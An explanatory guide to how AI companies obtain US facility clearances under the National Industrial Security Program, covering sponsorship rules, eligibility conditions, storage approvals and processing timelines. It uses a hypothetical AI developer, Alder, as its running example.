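# Facility Clearances for AI Companies: Sponsorship and Eligibility under the US National Industrial Security Program

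## What is a facility clearance, and what does it allow?

A facility clearance is the US government's finding that a company is eligible to receive classified information, up to a stated classification level. Despite the name, it applies to an organisation, not a building. Before granting one, the government examines who owns and runs the company, whose laws it is organised under and how it has conducted its business. Until the company is cleared, its employees may not see classified information in their work for it, even if they hold personal security clearances.

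The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) is the Defense Department body that processes and supervises most facility clearances. It oversees more than 12,500 cleared facilities, according to *Industrial Security* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO took this figure from a November 2024 DCSA overview, and it is close to the 12,519 facilities DCSA oversaw in fiscal year 2023. The number of cleared companies must be smaller, because one company can have several cleared facilities.

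Newcomers often mistake other government approvals for a facility clearance. An imaginary AI developer, Alder, illustrates the differences. Alder is a Delaware corporation with an office in San Francisco. It trains large language models and sells them to businesses. An Army command wants Alder's engineers to read a Secret document on how its analysts sort drone footage, and then adapt a model to the job.

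### Classified information and the people who may see it

President Barack Obama laid down the basic rules on classification in *Executive Order 13526* (2009). Officials may classify information only if the government owns it, controls it, produced it or had someone produce it. The subject must fall within one of eight categories, which include military plans, intelligence activities, and scientific or technological matters relating to national security. The official must also be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do, and the expected damage fixes the level:

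- Confidential, where disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause damage to national security;
- Secret, where the damage would be serious;
- Top Secret, where it would be exceptionally grave.

Top Secret is the highest of the three classification levels. Material described as "above Top Secret" usually belongs to a category that adds restrictions to those of its level. The category most likely to matter to an AI company is sensitive compartmented information (SCI), which concerns intelligence sources and methods. Nuclear weapons data falls under separate rules in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, where the main category is Restricted Data.

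Executive Order 13526 also sets three conditions for seeing classified information. An agency head or designee must have found the person eligible, the person must have signed an approved nondisclosure agreement, and the person must need the particular information for an authorised government purpose (the "need to know"). "A clearance" usually means eligibility, which is a standing status. Need to know depends on the document, so an engineer with a Top Secret clearance has no general right to read Top Secret files, or even Confidential ones. The exceptions are narrow and chiefly for emergencies. An agency head may disclose classified information to people who are not otherwise eligible when there is an imminent threat to life, or in defence of the homeland.

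All three conditions apply to individuals. When an individual works for a contractor, the government also applies a condition to the employer through the National Industrial Security Program, which has existed since 1993.

### The National Industrial Security Program

President George H. W. Bush signed *Executive Order 12829* (1993), which replaced federal agencies' separate industrial security programmes with a single National Industrial Security Program (NISP). The order was based on the concerns that classified information in private hands needs protection equivalent to what it gets inside the executive branch, and that redundant or overlapping requirements hold back the country's economic and technological interests. The programme covers current, prospective and former contractors, licensees and grantees, and applies to every executive department and agency.

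The National Security Council sets the programme's overall policy direction. Below it, the Information Security Oversight Office, a small office within the National Archives, monitors how agencies and companies carry it out. The office can require an agency to change an industrial security rule that conflicts with the order, although the agency may appeal to the Council. The Secretary of Defense is the programme's executive agent, so the Defense Department does most of the work of assessing and inspecting companies.

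Two regulations in Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations (CFR) implement the order. The Information Security Oversight Office wrote the one for agencies, *32 CFR Part 2004 National Industrial Security Directive* (2018), which tells them how to decide whether a company is eligible, what security instructions to put in a contract and who supervises whom. Companies' obligations are in 32 CFR Part 117, the National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM), which the Defense Department issues with the agreement of the other agencies in charge. The manual also applies to executive departments, according to the *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020) in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of its regulations.

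Five agencies, which the regulations call cognizant security agencies, can decide whether a company is eligible: the Defense Department, the Department of Energy, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Department of Homeland Security. The Defense Department acts through DCSA, which it formed in 2019 by merging three older security organisations. DCSA serves the Defense Department's own components and, by agreement, 35 other departments and agencies. It estimates that it covers 90 to 95 per cent of the federal government's classified contracts, a figure GAO repeats.

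Which agency examines Alder therefore depends on its customer. If the Army or the Treasury hires the company, DCSA does the examination. If the Central Intelligence Agency hires it, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence is responsible. The Department of Energy keeps authority over the nuclear information in its own programmes. If several of these bodies would release classified information to Alder, they are supposed to agree on one to take charge, and none should repeat an examination that another has completed. Alder may still have to go through the process twice if one agency cannot acknowledge to another that it has cleared the company.

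The Army command that wants Alder's help is the contracting agency. It chooses the company, pays it and tells it which information is classified and at what level, but it does not grant the clearance.

### What the government decides when it clears a company

"Facility clearance", or FCL, is the name that some US security agencies give to a favourable "entity eligibility determination". The eCFR's *§ 117.3 Acronyms and Definitions* defines this determination as an assessment, by one of the five cognizant security agencies, of whether an entity is eligible for access to classified information at a certain level and all lower levels. The word "facility" can be misleading, because the agencies mostly assess organisations. The entity may be a whole corporation, a subsidiary, a branch or a particular site, depending on how the company is organised and where it needs access.

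A determination may be broad, or the agency may limit it to one contract, one sponsoring agency or one set of circumstances. A Top Secret facility clearance does not by itself give a company access to Restricted Data or SCI, because the government must separately decide whether the company meets the extra requirements of the agency that controls the information. Some favourable determinations are not facility clearances. For example, Homeland Security has a programme for sharing classified cybersecurity information with owners of critical infrastructure, and a company that it approves under that programme cannot present the approval elsewhere as a facility clearance.

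Before granting any of this, the cognizant security agency must conclude that the company's access would meet a legitimate need of the US government or a foreign government and is consistent with national security interests (eCFR, *§ 117.9 Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*). Alder cannot apply for itself; the Army, or a contractor that already holds a clearance, has to sponsor it.

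Suppose DCSA clears Alder at the Secret level. Alder as an organisation is then eligible for the Secret and Confidential information that its government work requires. It is not entitled to any particular document, and none of its engineers can read classified documents yet.

### Reading the document: company and personnel clearances

An Alder engineer can open the Army's document only if the government has cleared both the company and the engineer, and the engineer has signed the nondisclosure agreement and needs the document for the work. The government can process the company and its staff at the same time, but under the eCFR's eligibility rules, the engineers get no access until both decisions are favourable.

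Neither clearance substitutes for the other. Hiring a former Air Force officer whom the government has already found eligible for Top Secret would not give Alder a facility clearance. A facility clearance also does not clear the company's employees. Alder could have several hundred employees and need personnel clearances only for the engineers on the Army job and for the senior manager and security officials whom the rules require to be cleared.

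An agency can also give an individual access outside the NISP, and Part 117 does not affect that power. For example, an intelligence agency might clear Alder's chief scientist as an individual adviser and brief her on a threat. She could not repeat the briefing to her colleagues, and Alder would still be an uncleared company.

Alder still needs a facility clearance even if it signs the main contract with the Army and passes every classified task to a cleared subcontractor. Alder's clearance must be at the subcontractor's level or higher.

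### Keeping the document: approval to store

Under the regulatory definition, a facility clearance "does not convey authority to store classified information." For that, the cognizant security agency must separately approve what the regulations call the company's safeguarding capability. The need for storage must come from the contracting agency. Under the Information Security Oversight Office's directive, the Army must attach to the contract a specification of the classified work, including where Alder will see or hold the information. If the Army is content for Alder's engineers to read the document at an Army building, Alder has no basis for asking to keep a copy in San Francisco.

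Most cleared facilities hold no classified material on site. DCSA officials told GAO that roughly 8,000 are "access elsewhere" facilities, whose staff see classified material only at government sites or other contractors' premises. GAO's inspection figures support that number. In fiscal year 2023, two thirds of the 12,519 facilities (a little over 8,300) were on the slower inspection cycle meant for sites that hold nothing classified and have no foreign ownership concerns. Companies that hold nothing classified are still responsible for protecting what their staff see, because the eCFR's *§ 117.7 Procedures* gives a contractor the same duty to protect classified information on government premises as on its own.

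If the Army requires Alder to hold the document, Alder must store it in a government-approved security container, a vault built to a federal standard or a specially constructed open storage area, according to the eCFR's *§ 117.15 Safeguarding classified information*. To load Secret footage onto its own machines and fine-tune a model, Alder also needs approval for the computer system. DCSA specialists examine and authorise such systems, and the agency oversees about 5,500 classified systems in industry.

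### Discussing it in the office: ordinary rooms and intelligence rooms

Discussing the Army's document does not require a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), although people in the industry often speak as if any classified conversation did. Part 117 forbids cleared staff to discuss classified information over unsecured telephones, in public places or in any other way that lets unauthorised people intercept it. Two Alder engineers with the right clearances and a need to know could satisfy that rule in a closed office where nobody can overhear them, provided that the Army's contract allows classified access at Alder's premises. They would not satisfy it on an open-plan floor with a voice assistant on the desk.

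A SCIF is a room, or a group of rooms, that an intelligence authority has accredited for SCI. Under Intelligence Community Directive 705, people may store, process or discuss SCI only in accredited space. The accrediting official checks the wall construction, the locks and alarms, and how well the room contains sound and electronic signals. The Director of National Intelligence keeps authority over access to SCI under Executive Order 12829, so DCSA's approval of Alder's safe would not cover SCI. People may confuse the two approvals partly because DCSA can use Directive 705 as a standard when it approves an alarm system for ordinary classified storage.

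If the Army's document were SCI, Alder would need the company clearance, engineers whom the government had approved for SCI, and an accredited room. It could build the room itself or use one belonging to the government or another contractor.

### Selling a model: authorisation of the product

Alder may never need access to classified information. If the Department of Agriculture wants to buy a chatbot for drafting unclassified correspondence, it needs to know whether the service will protect government data. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) gives agencies a common security assessment for cloud services that hold unclassified federal information, covering areas such as encryption, access controls, logging and breach handling. The agency that buys the service then authorises its use on its own systems. Alder does not need a facility clearance for any of this.

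The Defense Department adds its own impact levels for cloud services. Level 2 is for public and other low-sensitivity information, Levels 4 and 5 cover controlled but unclassified information of increasing sensitivity, and Level 6 covers information classified up to Secret. An authorisation at any of these levels applies to a particular service in a particular configuration, and does not establish that the developer of the model inside the service is eligible to access classified information.

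At Level 6, whether Alder needs a facility clearance depends on whose staff do the work. If Alder runs the Secret service itself, its administrators can reach Secret data, so Alder needs a facility clearance as well as authorisation for the service. Alternatively, Alder can license its model to a cleared cloud provider, which installs and operates it on a Secret network. Part 117 treats a contract as classified when the contractor and its employees need access to classified information to perform it. If Alder delivered only files and unclassified documentation, its contract would fall outside that definition, and its model could be used on military secrets without Alder holding a clearance.

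The arrangement holds only while Alder's staff stay away from the data. Part 117 also applies when a job requires no knowledge of classified information but ordinary physical measures cannot stop the workers from seeing or overhearing it. Suppose an Alder technician comes to repair the model in a room where live Secret footage is on screen. The repair doesn't require seeing the footage, but the visit brings Alder within the programme unless the operator can blank the screens and keep the conversation out of earshot.

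## Who can sponsor a company, and what counts as a need?

Alder cannot ask DCSA for its own clearance. Under § 117.9(a)(10) of the eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a contractor or prospective contractor "cannot apply for its own entity eligibility determination." Only a contracting agency or an already cleared contractor can ask on its behalf.

Sponsorship is allowed at any stage of a contract or agreement when the company needs classified access to take part. The rule expressly includes the solicitation stage, when an agency is still inviting and comparing bids. The Army command can therefore sponsor Alder before hiring it, but it must have a reason Alder needs to see classified information at that point.

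Under § 117.9(c)(1), that reason must be a need for classified access in connection with a legitimate requirement of the US government or a foreign government. Alder's hope of entering the defence market does not qualify, because the requirement must be a government's. Even a genuine need does not guarantee a clearance, since DCSA must still examine Alder's owners, managers and record. *Getting a Facility Clearance & Considering FOCI* (Kitzman, 2025), a DCSA briefing, puts the review of need before the review of the company's own paperwork.

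A foreign government can also be a sponsor, because Part 2004, the regulation for agencies, allows it to be a contracting agency, according to the eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program (NISP)* (2018). Alder's need could therefore arise from work for an allied defence ministry. A sponsoring contractor must be "currently cleared", but the rule sets no minimum level. Jones infers in *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a July 2026 post on a recruitment site's blog, that a company with a Secret clearance might sponsor another for Top Secret. This is consistent with the rule's wording, but it would rarely help a subcontractor, because a prime contractor (the company that signs the main contract with the agency) must hold a clearance at least as high as its subcontractors'.

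### Agreements that are not purchases

A sponsor does not have to be buying anything. Part 2004 defines "contracts or agreements" as any arrangement between an agency and an entity, or between two agencies. Its non-exhaustive list includes contracts, subcontracts, licences, certificates, memoranda of understanding, service agreements between agencies, programmes, projects and "other legitimate U.S. or foreign government requirements." The definition of an entity is equally broad and includes partnerships, societies, institutions and grantees. A non-profit AI laboratory on a research grant could therefore qualify for sponsorship, as could a corporation with a weapons contract.

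Suppose Homeland Security and Alder sign a memorandum of understanding under which Alder's researchers help design tests of its models' capabilities, and some of the test material is Secret. The memorandum is an agreement even if neither side pays the other. If the researchers must see the Secret material to do their part, Alder has a need that Homeland Security can present to DCSA.

The definition excludes a contract between Alder and a bank, however sensitive the bank's data, because no agency is a party and the contract doesn't serve a government requirement. A subcontract between two private companies does count, because it passes down part of the government work. Part 2004 also excludes the agreements that companies make to reduce foreign influence over themselves, so a company cannot use one to show that it needs a clearance. The arrangement must also require access to classified information.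 If Alder only sent Homeland Security its own test results and received unclassified comments in return, the memorandum would not justify a clearance.

Some evidence suggests that the government has applied the wide definition in practice. *New Facility Clearance Sponsorship*, a pamphlet from about 2013 by the Defense Security Service, a predecessor of DCSA, included a cooperative research and development agreement among its examples of documents that could justify a request. Under such an agreement, a government laboratory and an outside partner share research work. DCSA's more recent descriptions are narrower. Kitzman's briefing and the agency's instructions to sponsors both refer to a need for classified information in performing "a classified contract". A briefing slide cannot narrow a regulation, but a sponsor that relies on a memorandum should expect to explain why it counts.

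### What the sponsor files and what DCSA checks

The sponsor files its request in DCSA's online National Industrial Security System. According to DCSA's *Submitting a Sponsorship Request* (2020), it must identify:

- the company, with its address and the supplier code that the Defense Logistics Agency has assigned to it;
- the employee who will serve as facility security officer, the person in charge of the company's security programme;
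- the contract, the level of clearance and any level of storage that the work requires;
- an official at the contracting agency who can answer DCSA's questions.

The sponsor must also attach a justification, and DCSA gives a DD Form 254 as an example. The Defense Department uses this form to state a contract's security requirements, and its *Instructions for Completing DD Form 254* (2018) apply it to contracts that require access to classified information. Part 2004 uses the form's generic name, "contract security classification specification", and sets out what one must contain. For Alder's job, the Army would state that the information is Secret, that the engineers will read it at an Army building, and whether the work involves any special category of access. It would also identify the guides that show which details about the footage are classified, say what Alder may disclose about the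 contract, and name the officials who interpret these requirements. If the work changed, the Army would have to revise the specification.

The form is good evidence of need because it comes from the Army, which decides what is Secret and what the contract requires.

According to Jones, a sponsoring agency that has already awarded the contract also supplies the statement of work, which describes the tasks. A sponsoring contractor may also need the contracting agency's authorisation to pass the security requirements down to a subcontractor. In a briefing on facility clearances, DCSA (2019) listed the lack of this authorisation among its main reasons for rejecting requests. The older Defense Security Service pamphlet called for this authorisation, which could be an email, where the subcontract involved intelligence, communications security, NATO information or certain nuclear weapons design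 information.

The online form also has a box for explaining why the company needs access, and DCSA warns sponsors that its reviewers may not understand technical answers. A sponsor of an AI company could easily write too technical an answer, such as a paragraph on fine-tuning a vision model, and the reviewer would learn little from it. A sentence like "Alder's engineers must read a Secret guide in order to label the footage" would explain the need for access.

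DCSA then checks that the request is complete and consistent, and that the company needs access to classified information to do the work. It will probably contact the official the sponsor named, and it may reject the request if it cannot reach that person promptly. It can accept the request, reject it or ask for more information. Under DCSA's *Updated Sponsorship and Facility Clearance Package Submission Procedures* (2023), the agency returns an incomplete request with a list of faults and a deadline. If the same faults remain when the request comes back, DCSA removes it from the queue and the sponsor has to start again. DCSA tells the company when it returns or rejects the request, but refers the company to the sponsor for details.

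### How often requests fail

According to the Defense Security Service pamphlet, the agency received about 80 new requests a week, or roughly 4,000 a year, and rejected about a third, sending them back to the sponsor. These figures are more than a decade old, though people still repeat them. By 2019, DCSA was reporting just over 2,500 requests and 1,200 new clearances a year.

DCSA's 2023 procedures gave a rejection rate of 53 per cent for sponsorship requests, the nearest recent equivalent to the old one-third figure. The average request went through the agency 1.93 times. DCSA wanted to cut the rejection rate to about 15 per cent and the average number of passes to 1.1. Jones, citing DCSA's December 2025 newsletter, reports that the agency handles 1,500 to 1,700 packages a year and returns 67 per cent as incomplete. Those packages include both sponsors' requests and the paperwork that companies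 file afterwards, so the 67 per cent figure is not evidence of whether sponsorship has become harder since 2023. Jones also reports, from DCSA's budget documents, that the agency issued 1,132 facility clearances in fiscal year 2025.

A high rejection rate does not mean that DCSA finds most companies to have no need. Its 2019 list of common reasons mixed two problems: requests whose documents were missing or contradictory, and requests for work that involved nothing classified, or nothing classified yet. The list did not give the share of each. The average of nearly two passes suggests that sponsors repair many of the failures. DCSA seems to take the same view. In March 2026 one of its officials told an advisory committee of government and industry members that the agency was drafting a new handbook to reduce rework and rejections for newcomers' sponsorship packages, according to ISOO's *National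 Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026). (ISOO is the Information Security Oversight Office.)

### Why companies cannot apply for themselves

The sponsorship rule limits clearances to companies that need them, because each cleared company is another place from which classified information can leak. GAO reports that in 2023 DCSA reviewed thousands of incidents in which foreign entities had probably tried to obtain classified information or technology from industry. In fiscal year 2025, DCSA documented 815 security violations by contractors. Part 2004 sets a similar limit within companies by requiring inspectors to check that a cleared company gives access to no more employees than its contracts require.

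Limited capacity is another reason for requiring a sponsor. DCSA had 479 people working on industrial security in fiscal year 2025, or about one for every 26 cleared facilities, and some were headquarters staff who do not conduct inspections. The government also pays to process clearances, including the investigations of a company's managers. If any company could apply, taxpayers would pay to vet businesses that might never see classified information.

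These arguments justify limiting the number of cleared companies, but a fee or a quota could do that too. The better argument for requiring a sponsor is that an uncleared company cannot show the need by itself. It hasn't seen the information and has no authority to say what is classified, so DCSA would have to ask the contracting agency anyway.

Startups complain that the result is circular because they need a clearance to win the work that would justify one. How true this is depends on how the agency runs its competition.

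### A developer bidding on a classified solicitation

Suppose the Army invites bids for the drone footage job, and bidders must read a Secret annex to work out a price. Alder then has a need for access before the contract is awarded. The Army can sponsor Alder straight away if it approves that early access in writing. Alder can also name the employees who will prepare the bid, so that the government can start on their personal clearances.

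Now suppose the solicitation contains nothing classified, although the work will involve classified information. DCSA would reject a sponsorship request at this stage, because Alder can bid without access to classified information. This has been a common ground for rejection since at least the old pamphlet. If Alder wins, the Army can award the contract and sponsor it then. Alder's engineers may begin the unclassified parts while DCSA processes the clearance, but they may not work on the classified parts. Prospective subcontractors are in the same position. Jones cites § 117.17 of the manual, which lets them receive and bid on a solicitation without a clearance if it requires no classified access before award.

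So the rule itself isn't circular. In a primer for the law firm Cooley, Fletcher likewise writes that the need arises when a company wins a contract or, in some cases, pursues one. But an agency can make the process circular by accepting bids only from companies that already hold a clearance. According to PubKGroup, GAO, which also rules on bid protests, upheld such a requirement in a Homeland Security solicitation for financial and programme management support. GAO found that the requirement did not unduly restrict competition, because the department had shown that it needed a contractor with a Secret clearance.

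Even where newcomers may bid, a cleared rival can start the classified work on the first day. The contracting agency is supposed to leave enough time for clearances at each stage, but a programme manager with a deadline has a reason to prefer a company that is already cleared. The Federation of American Scientists' *Shared Classified Commercial Coworking Spaces* argues that the burden of getting and keeping a clearance often puts companies new to defence at a disadvantage. It contrasts their success in selling commercial products for unclassified use with their difficulties in classified work.

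Some of the complaints are about access to secure rooms more than clearances. The Defense Innovation Board's *Lowering Barriers to Innovation* (2024) found that restrictions on the use of SCIFs make it harder for small businesses to compete for contracts, and recommended opening SCIFs to outsiders with the right clearances. In September 2026 the Defense Department launched a Secure Space Network to provide more accredited workspaces. Holland & Knight (2026) point out that using one of these workspaces does not qualify a company to see classified information, and that the company must still hold a facility clearance to perform a classified contract. A startup without a sponsor for that clearance therefore gains little from a shared workspace.

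Companies also want to hear about the military's classified problems before any solicitation exists, so they can build the right product. According to Vincent (2026), in *DIU moves to prototype new contract model that will fast-track security clearances*, Defense Department officials have conceded this point, and the department's Defense Innovation Unit plans to sponsor selected startups through its new Bridge Program. It is hard to know how many companies the present rule keeps out, because DCSA's figures count the requests that sponsors made and omit companies that never found a sponsor.

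Alder may also lose the competition. If DCSA could not finish clearing Alder in time, and Alder did not cause the delay, the Army can ask DCSA to continue so that Alder qualifies for future classified work with any agency. But Part 2004 also directs DCSA to end Alder's eligibility if no classified contract or agreement follows the clearance, though it sets no deadline for an award. Alder could therefore hold a clearance for a while after losing, but could not count on keeping it.

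### A developer supplying a model to a cleared contractor

An aerospace company with a clearance and an Army contract wants to put Alder's model into its own system. If its staff install the files and run the model without help, Alder has no need for access. But if the model keeps mistaking tractors for missile launchers, and Alder's engineers must study the Secret footage to find out why, the aerospace company can sponsor Alder as its subcontractor.

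Under § 117.17, as Jones quotes it, a prime contractor must check a prospective subcontractor's status in a government database. If the subcontractor lacks the clearance that the work requires, the prime contractor "will request" that the security agency begin the process. Alder can insist on this request only after a customer has decided to give it work that involves classified access. The aerospace company may find it easier to have its own cleared engineers examine the footage and send Alder an unclassified description of the fault. Alder would then no longer need access, so there would be no grounds for sponsoring it.

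### A prime contractor whose subcontractors alone see secrets

Alder might instead win the Army contract itself and give every classified task to a subcontractor. Its own staff would see no classified information, but Alder would still need a facility clearance as the prime contractor. The Army's requirement as a whole establishes the need, so the Army can sponsor Alder.

Part 2004 also generally requires DCSA to find a company eligible before considering that company's subcontractors. If neither Alder nor its chosen partner held a clearance, any problem with Alder's owners or managers could delay the partner too.

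There is an exception for corporate groups. When a subsidiary will do all the classified work, DCSA may formally exclude the parent from access to classified information instead of clearing it. Fletcher notes that some companies set up subsidiaries solely for US government business, with the demands of classified work in mind. Alder could do the same and have the Army sponsor the subsidiary. The exception covers only parents and their subsidiaries, so Alder could not use it to stay uncleared while an independent subcontractor did the classified work.

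### A developer selling only unclassified software

The Department of Agriculture's chatbot doesn't give Alder a need for a clearance, and neither would an unclassified chatbot for the Army or the CIA. That need depends on the information the company's work requires, however secret the customer's other business is.

A requirement for background checks does not justify sponsoring a company unless the work also involves access to classified information. An agency may insist on vetting the Alder employees who will administer an unclassified but sensitive system, and may even ask that they be eligible for a personnel clearance. DCSA's 2019 briefing gave, as an example of a request it rejects, a services contract or IT post that carries an eligibility requirement but involves no access to classified information. DCSA's handbook for companies, which Jones quotes, also distinguishes needing background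 investigations from needing classified access. In such cases the agency has to arrange the investigations itself.

If the agency later needed Alder's staff to work on a classified system, or in a room where they could not avoid seeing classified information, it could sponsor Alder with a new or revised contract showing the need.

### A developer that wants to reassure its customers

Alder's banking customers want to know how well it protects their data, and its sales director thinks a Secret clearance would impress them. Alder has no government requirement for a clearance, so nobody can sponsor it for one. A friendly defence contractor could file a request as a favour, but it would have no classified task to describe and no agency official to confirm one.

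Even if Alder obtained a clearance through its Army work, it also could not use it to market itself to banks. Under § 117.9(a)(9), a contractor may not use a favourable determination "for advertising or promotional purposes." Alder could still mention in a job advertisement that a post requires a personnel clearance.

A frontier AI developer may have a weightier motive, which is to get government scrutiny and advice because foreign spies are trying to steal its model weights. That danger doesn't count under the sponsorship test, because the weights are the company's own property and protecting them doesn't in itself require its staff to see classified information. Some part of the government would first have to want the developer to see such information, even for a limited clearance or for Homeland Security's critical infrastructure programme.

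## What happens after sponsorship, and how long does it take?

When DCSA accepts the Army's request, it emails Alder instructions and deadlines. Alder must then submit its business records and name its key management personnel, meaning the senior managers and security officials who control the company. Some of them must undergo background investigations while DCSA examines the company.

### The first 45 days

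DCSA counts its deadlines from this "welcome email". According to the DCSA web page that Jones quotes, governance documents and forms are due by Day 20, and requests to investigate the managers, with their electronic fingerprints, by Day 45. Weekends and holidays count. DCSA's *Facility Clearance (FCL) Orientation Handbook* (2021), which is still in circulation, allowed another 14 days for fingerprints, but Jones points out that the current page does not.

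By Day 20, Alder should expect to submit:

- the documents that set out how it is governed, such as its charter and by-laws;
- a chart of its owners, traced up to whoever controls the ultimate parent;
- a list of its key management personnel;
- letters appointing its two security officials;
- Standard Form 328, which discloses its foreign ties;
- DD Form 441, the security agreement in which it promises the Defense Department that it will follow the NISPOM.

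Companies often get these papers wrong. In 2023 DCSA reviewed the average facility clearance package 2.5 times and rejected 70 per cent of submissions, a worse record than for sponsorship requests. In December 2025 DCSA named three common faults. Many companies send a chart of their staff instead of their owners. Others give vague answers on Standard Form 328, especially about foreign contracts. Others submit a list of managers that contradicts their governance documents. Alder would make this mistake if it left its chair off the list when its by-laws gave the chair power over the chief executive.

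Twenty days is short for some of this work. At a March 2026 meeting of the programme's advisory committee, an industry member said that the foreign-ties form's question about agreements with foreign persons takes months of internal coordination, according to ISOO's minutes. Cooley GO's *Facility Security Clearance Basics* advises companies to prepare the material before they have a sponsor. If Alder resubmits the package with the same faults, DCSA discontinues it, but the Army's sponsorship remains in place.

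A faulty package also delays the investigations, because DCSA must approve the package before the managers can file their own forms. Alder therefore doesn't fully control whether it meets the Day 45 deadline. Jones suggests calling DCSA if it hasn't opened the investigation requests by about Day 30.

### Which managers need clearances

Three posts always require a personnel clearance under the eCFR's eligibility rules. The senior management official is the person in charge, who at Alder would be the chief executive. The other two are the facility security officer, whom the Army has already named in its sponsorship request, and the insider threat program senior official, who guards against employees misusing their access. The two security officials must be US citizens and employees of the company. One person may hold more than one post, so a small startup may need to put forward only one or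 two people.

Holding a clearance does not require these managers to read classified documents. Alder's insider threat official could remain eligible for years without attending a classified meeting.

The wider group of key management personnel includes anyone with a majority stake and anyone with direct or indirect authority to influence the company's management or its classified work. Jones cites a silent investor who can veto board decisions as an example. DCSA decides which of these people need clearances and which Alder may exclude from classified information instead.

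Alder's board excludes someone by passing a resolution in wording that the regulation prescribes. The resolution carries out DCSA's decision, so the board cannot use one to exempt its chief financial officer from an investigation that DCSA wants. Jones advises companies to collect background information in advance from every director and investor whom DCSA might require to hold a clearance.

Temporary exclusion is a separate procedure for companies that already hold a clearance. If Alder replaced its chief executive after DCSA had cleared the company, the new one could take the job while awaiting a personnel clearance. The board would have to record that the new chief executive would see nothing classified in the meantime, and a cleared employee would have to take over the post's security duties. Neither security official can use this procedure. Alder could not use it to enter the programme,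 because the exclusion has to result from a change in the company's circumstances.

### Investigating the managers

Each manager who needs a clearance fills in a long questionnaire about their past and gives fingerprints. DCSA investigates, and its adjudicators then decide whether the person is eligible. People who have held a clearance recently may avoid a new investigation, but anyone who has been without one for more than 24 months, such as a founder who left the Air Force three years ago, has to start again.

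ClearanceJobs reports from an advisory committee meeting that the latest averages for industry applicants are 197 days for a first Secret clearance and 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance. In both cases the decision takes longer than the investigation. For a Secret clearance, the investigation averages 59 days and the decision 117. These averages are not comparable with many older figures, because DCSA used to report only the fastest 90 per cent of cases.

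Decisions are slow partly because investigations have become faster. A DCSA official told the March 2026 meeting that clearing old investigations had sent a large number of cases to adjudicators, who then had a backlog of 3,000 Top Secret-tier cases and 9,000 Secret-tier cases. She expected a marked improvement by the next quarter, but ClearanceJobs reports that industry waiting times are still rising. In a review of the computer system that supports this vetting, GAO noted that federal agencies had missed their timeliness goals for nearly every phase of the process.

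Refusals are rare. The director of the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, which reviews proposed denials, told the same meeting that 98 per cent of applications and reinvestigations end favourably. If Alder's chief executive were refused, the company would need a different senior management official before DCSA could clear it.

### What DCSA examines in the company

DCSA must also decide whether the company itself is eligible. Apart from the need for access and the question of foreign influence, § 117.9(c) sets these conditions:

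- **Legal origin.** The company must exist under the laws of the United States, a state, the District of Columbia, an organised US territory or a federally acknowledged tribe. Alder qualifies as a Delaware corporation. A British AI developer would not, however many engineers it had in California, but its US subsidiary might.
- **Location.** It must be in the United States or its territorial areas.
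- **Conduct.** It must have a record of integrity and lawful conduct in its business dealings. The rule does not say which offences count or how far back DCSA may look.
- **Managers.** The people in the three required posts must obtain and keep their clearances, and the government must not have barred them from its contracts.
- **Staff.** It must have enough cleared employees to carry out the programme's requirements. The rule gives no number.
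- **Risk.** It must not, in the agency's judgement, pose an unacceptable risk to national security.
- **Other requirements.** It must meet any further conditions on classified access that come from the agency, a law or government-wide policy.

Alder can check most of these conditions for itself, but DCSA has wide discretion over the one on risk. A company could have clean accounts, American founders and a willing sponsor, and still fail because DCSA judged the risk too great. The conditions still apply after a company is cleared, so it can lose its clearance if it stops meeting them.

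### Interim clearances

DCSA can grant an interim facility clearance while the full investigations continue. Part 117 leaves this to the agency's "sole discretion" and sets no test, so a company cannot demand an interim clearance. According to Jones, the three conditions companies usually cite come from DCSA's 2021 handbook: no unresolved foreign ownership, managers cleared at the interim level, and a completed orientation.

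An interim clearance would let Alder begin some classified work months earlier, within the access limits that apply to temporary personnel clearances, but it is easier to lose than a final one. If the government withdrew the chief executive's temporary clearance, Alder would have to remove the chief executive from the post or lose its interim status. A founder-led startup could therefore have to choose between its leader and the contract. DCSA can also withdraw interim status if the company can't or won't complete the remaining steps.

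### Parents, subsidiaries and branches

Many startups have more than one legal entity. Suppose a holding company, Alder Group, owns Alder, the company the Army wants to hire. DCSA processes the parent and subsidiary separately. If it decides that the parent needs a clearance, that clearance must be at least as high as the subsidiary's. Alder Group's senior managers would then need clearances too, and any one of them could delay the result.

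DCSA examines the parent company even if it excludes the parent from classified information instead of clearing it. Under Part 2004, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, the agency must in either case consider everything relevant to whether the subsidiary's access would pose an unacceptable risk. Putting government work into a subsidiary can therefore reduce the number of executives who need clearances, but it does not exempt the owners from review.

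A branch office belongs to the same legal entity as its head office, so the rules are simpler. The head office must hold a clearance at least as high as any branch's, and DCSA decides whether a branch that needs access is eligible. A joint venture can qualify only if the partners set it up as a legal entity. If Alder and a drone maker merely signed a contract to work together, DCSA would have no entity to clear.

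This scheme does not suit universities well. Industry members of the advisory committee have asked DCSA to stop assessing universities as if they were structured like commercial companies, which could matter to an AI laboratory inside a university.

### Evidence on the total time

DCSA tells companies it is "unable to provide a timeline due to many variables." According to Jones, no DCSA, GAO or budget document gives an average, and the day counts that circulate online come from vendors' blogs.

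DCSA's budget request for fiscal year 2027 listed 247 waiting cases for fiscal year 2025, down from 307 and 482 in earlier figures, according to Jones. In March 2026, a DCSA official gave a higher count of 350 to 360 but said processing times were still falling, according to a National Archives transcript. The queue may have grown over the winter, or the two counts may cover different things.

The size of the queue does not give a reliable waiting time. At its fiscal year 2025 rate of 1,132 clearances a year, DCSA would work through 247 cases in about 80 days, or 355 cases in just under four months. But this calculation assumes that cases flow steadily and that the count covers the whole process from welcome email to decision, and the published figures establish neither. Jones rightly calls this kind of conversion "invented arithmetic". Eighty days is also far below the average time for one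 first-time Secret clearance. If it is anywhere near right, many of the companies in the queue must have managers who already hold clearances, or must be getting interim ones.

DCSA places much of the responsibility for delays on companies. The first factor it names is whether they respond by its deadlines. It also warns that a missing supplier code can cause significant delay or end the process, and that companies whose essential managers lack clearances may lose a lot of time.

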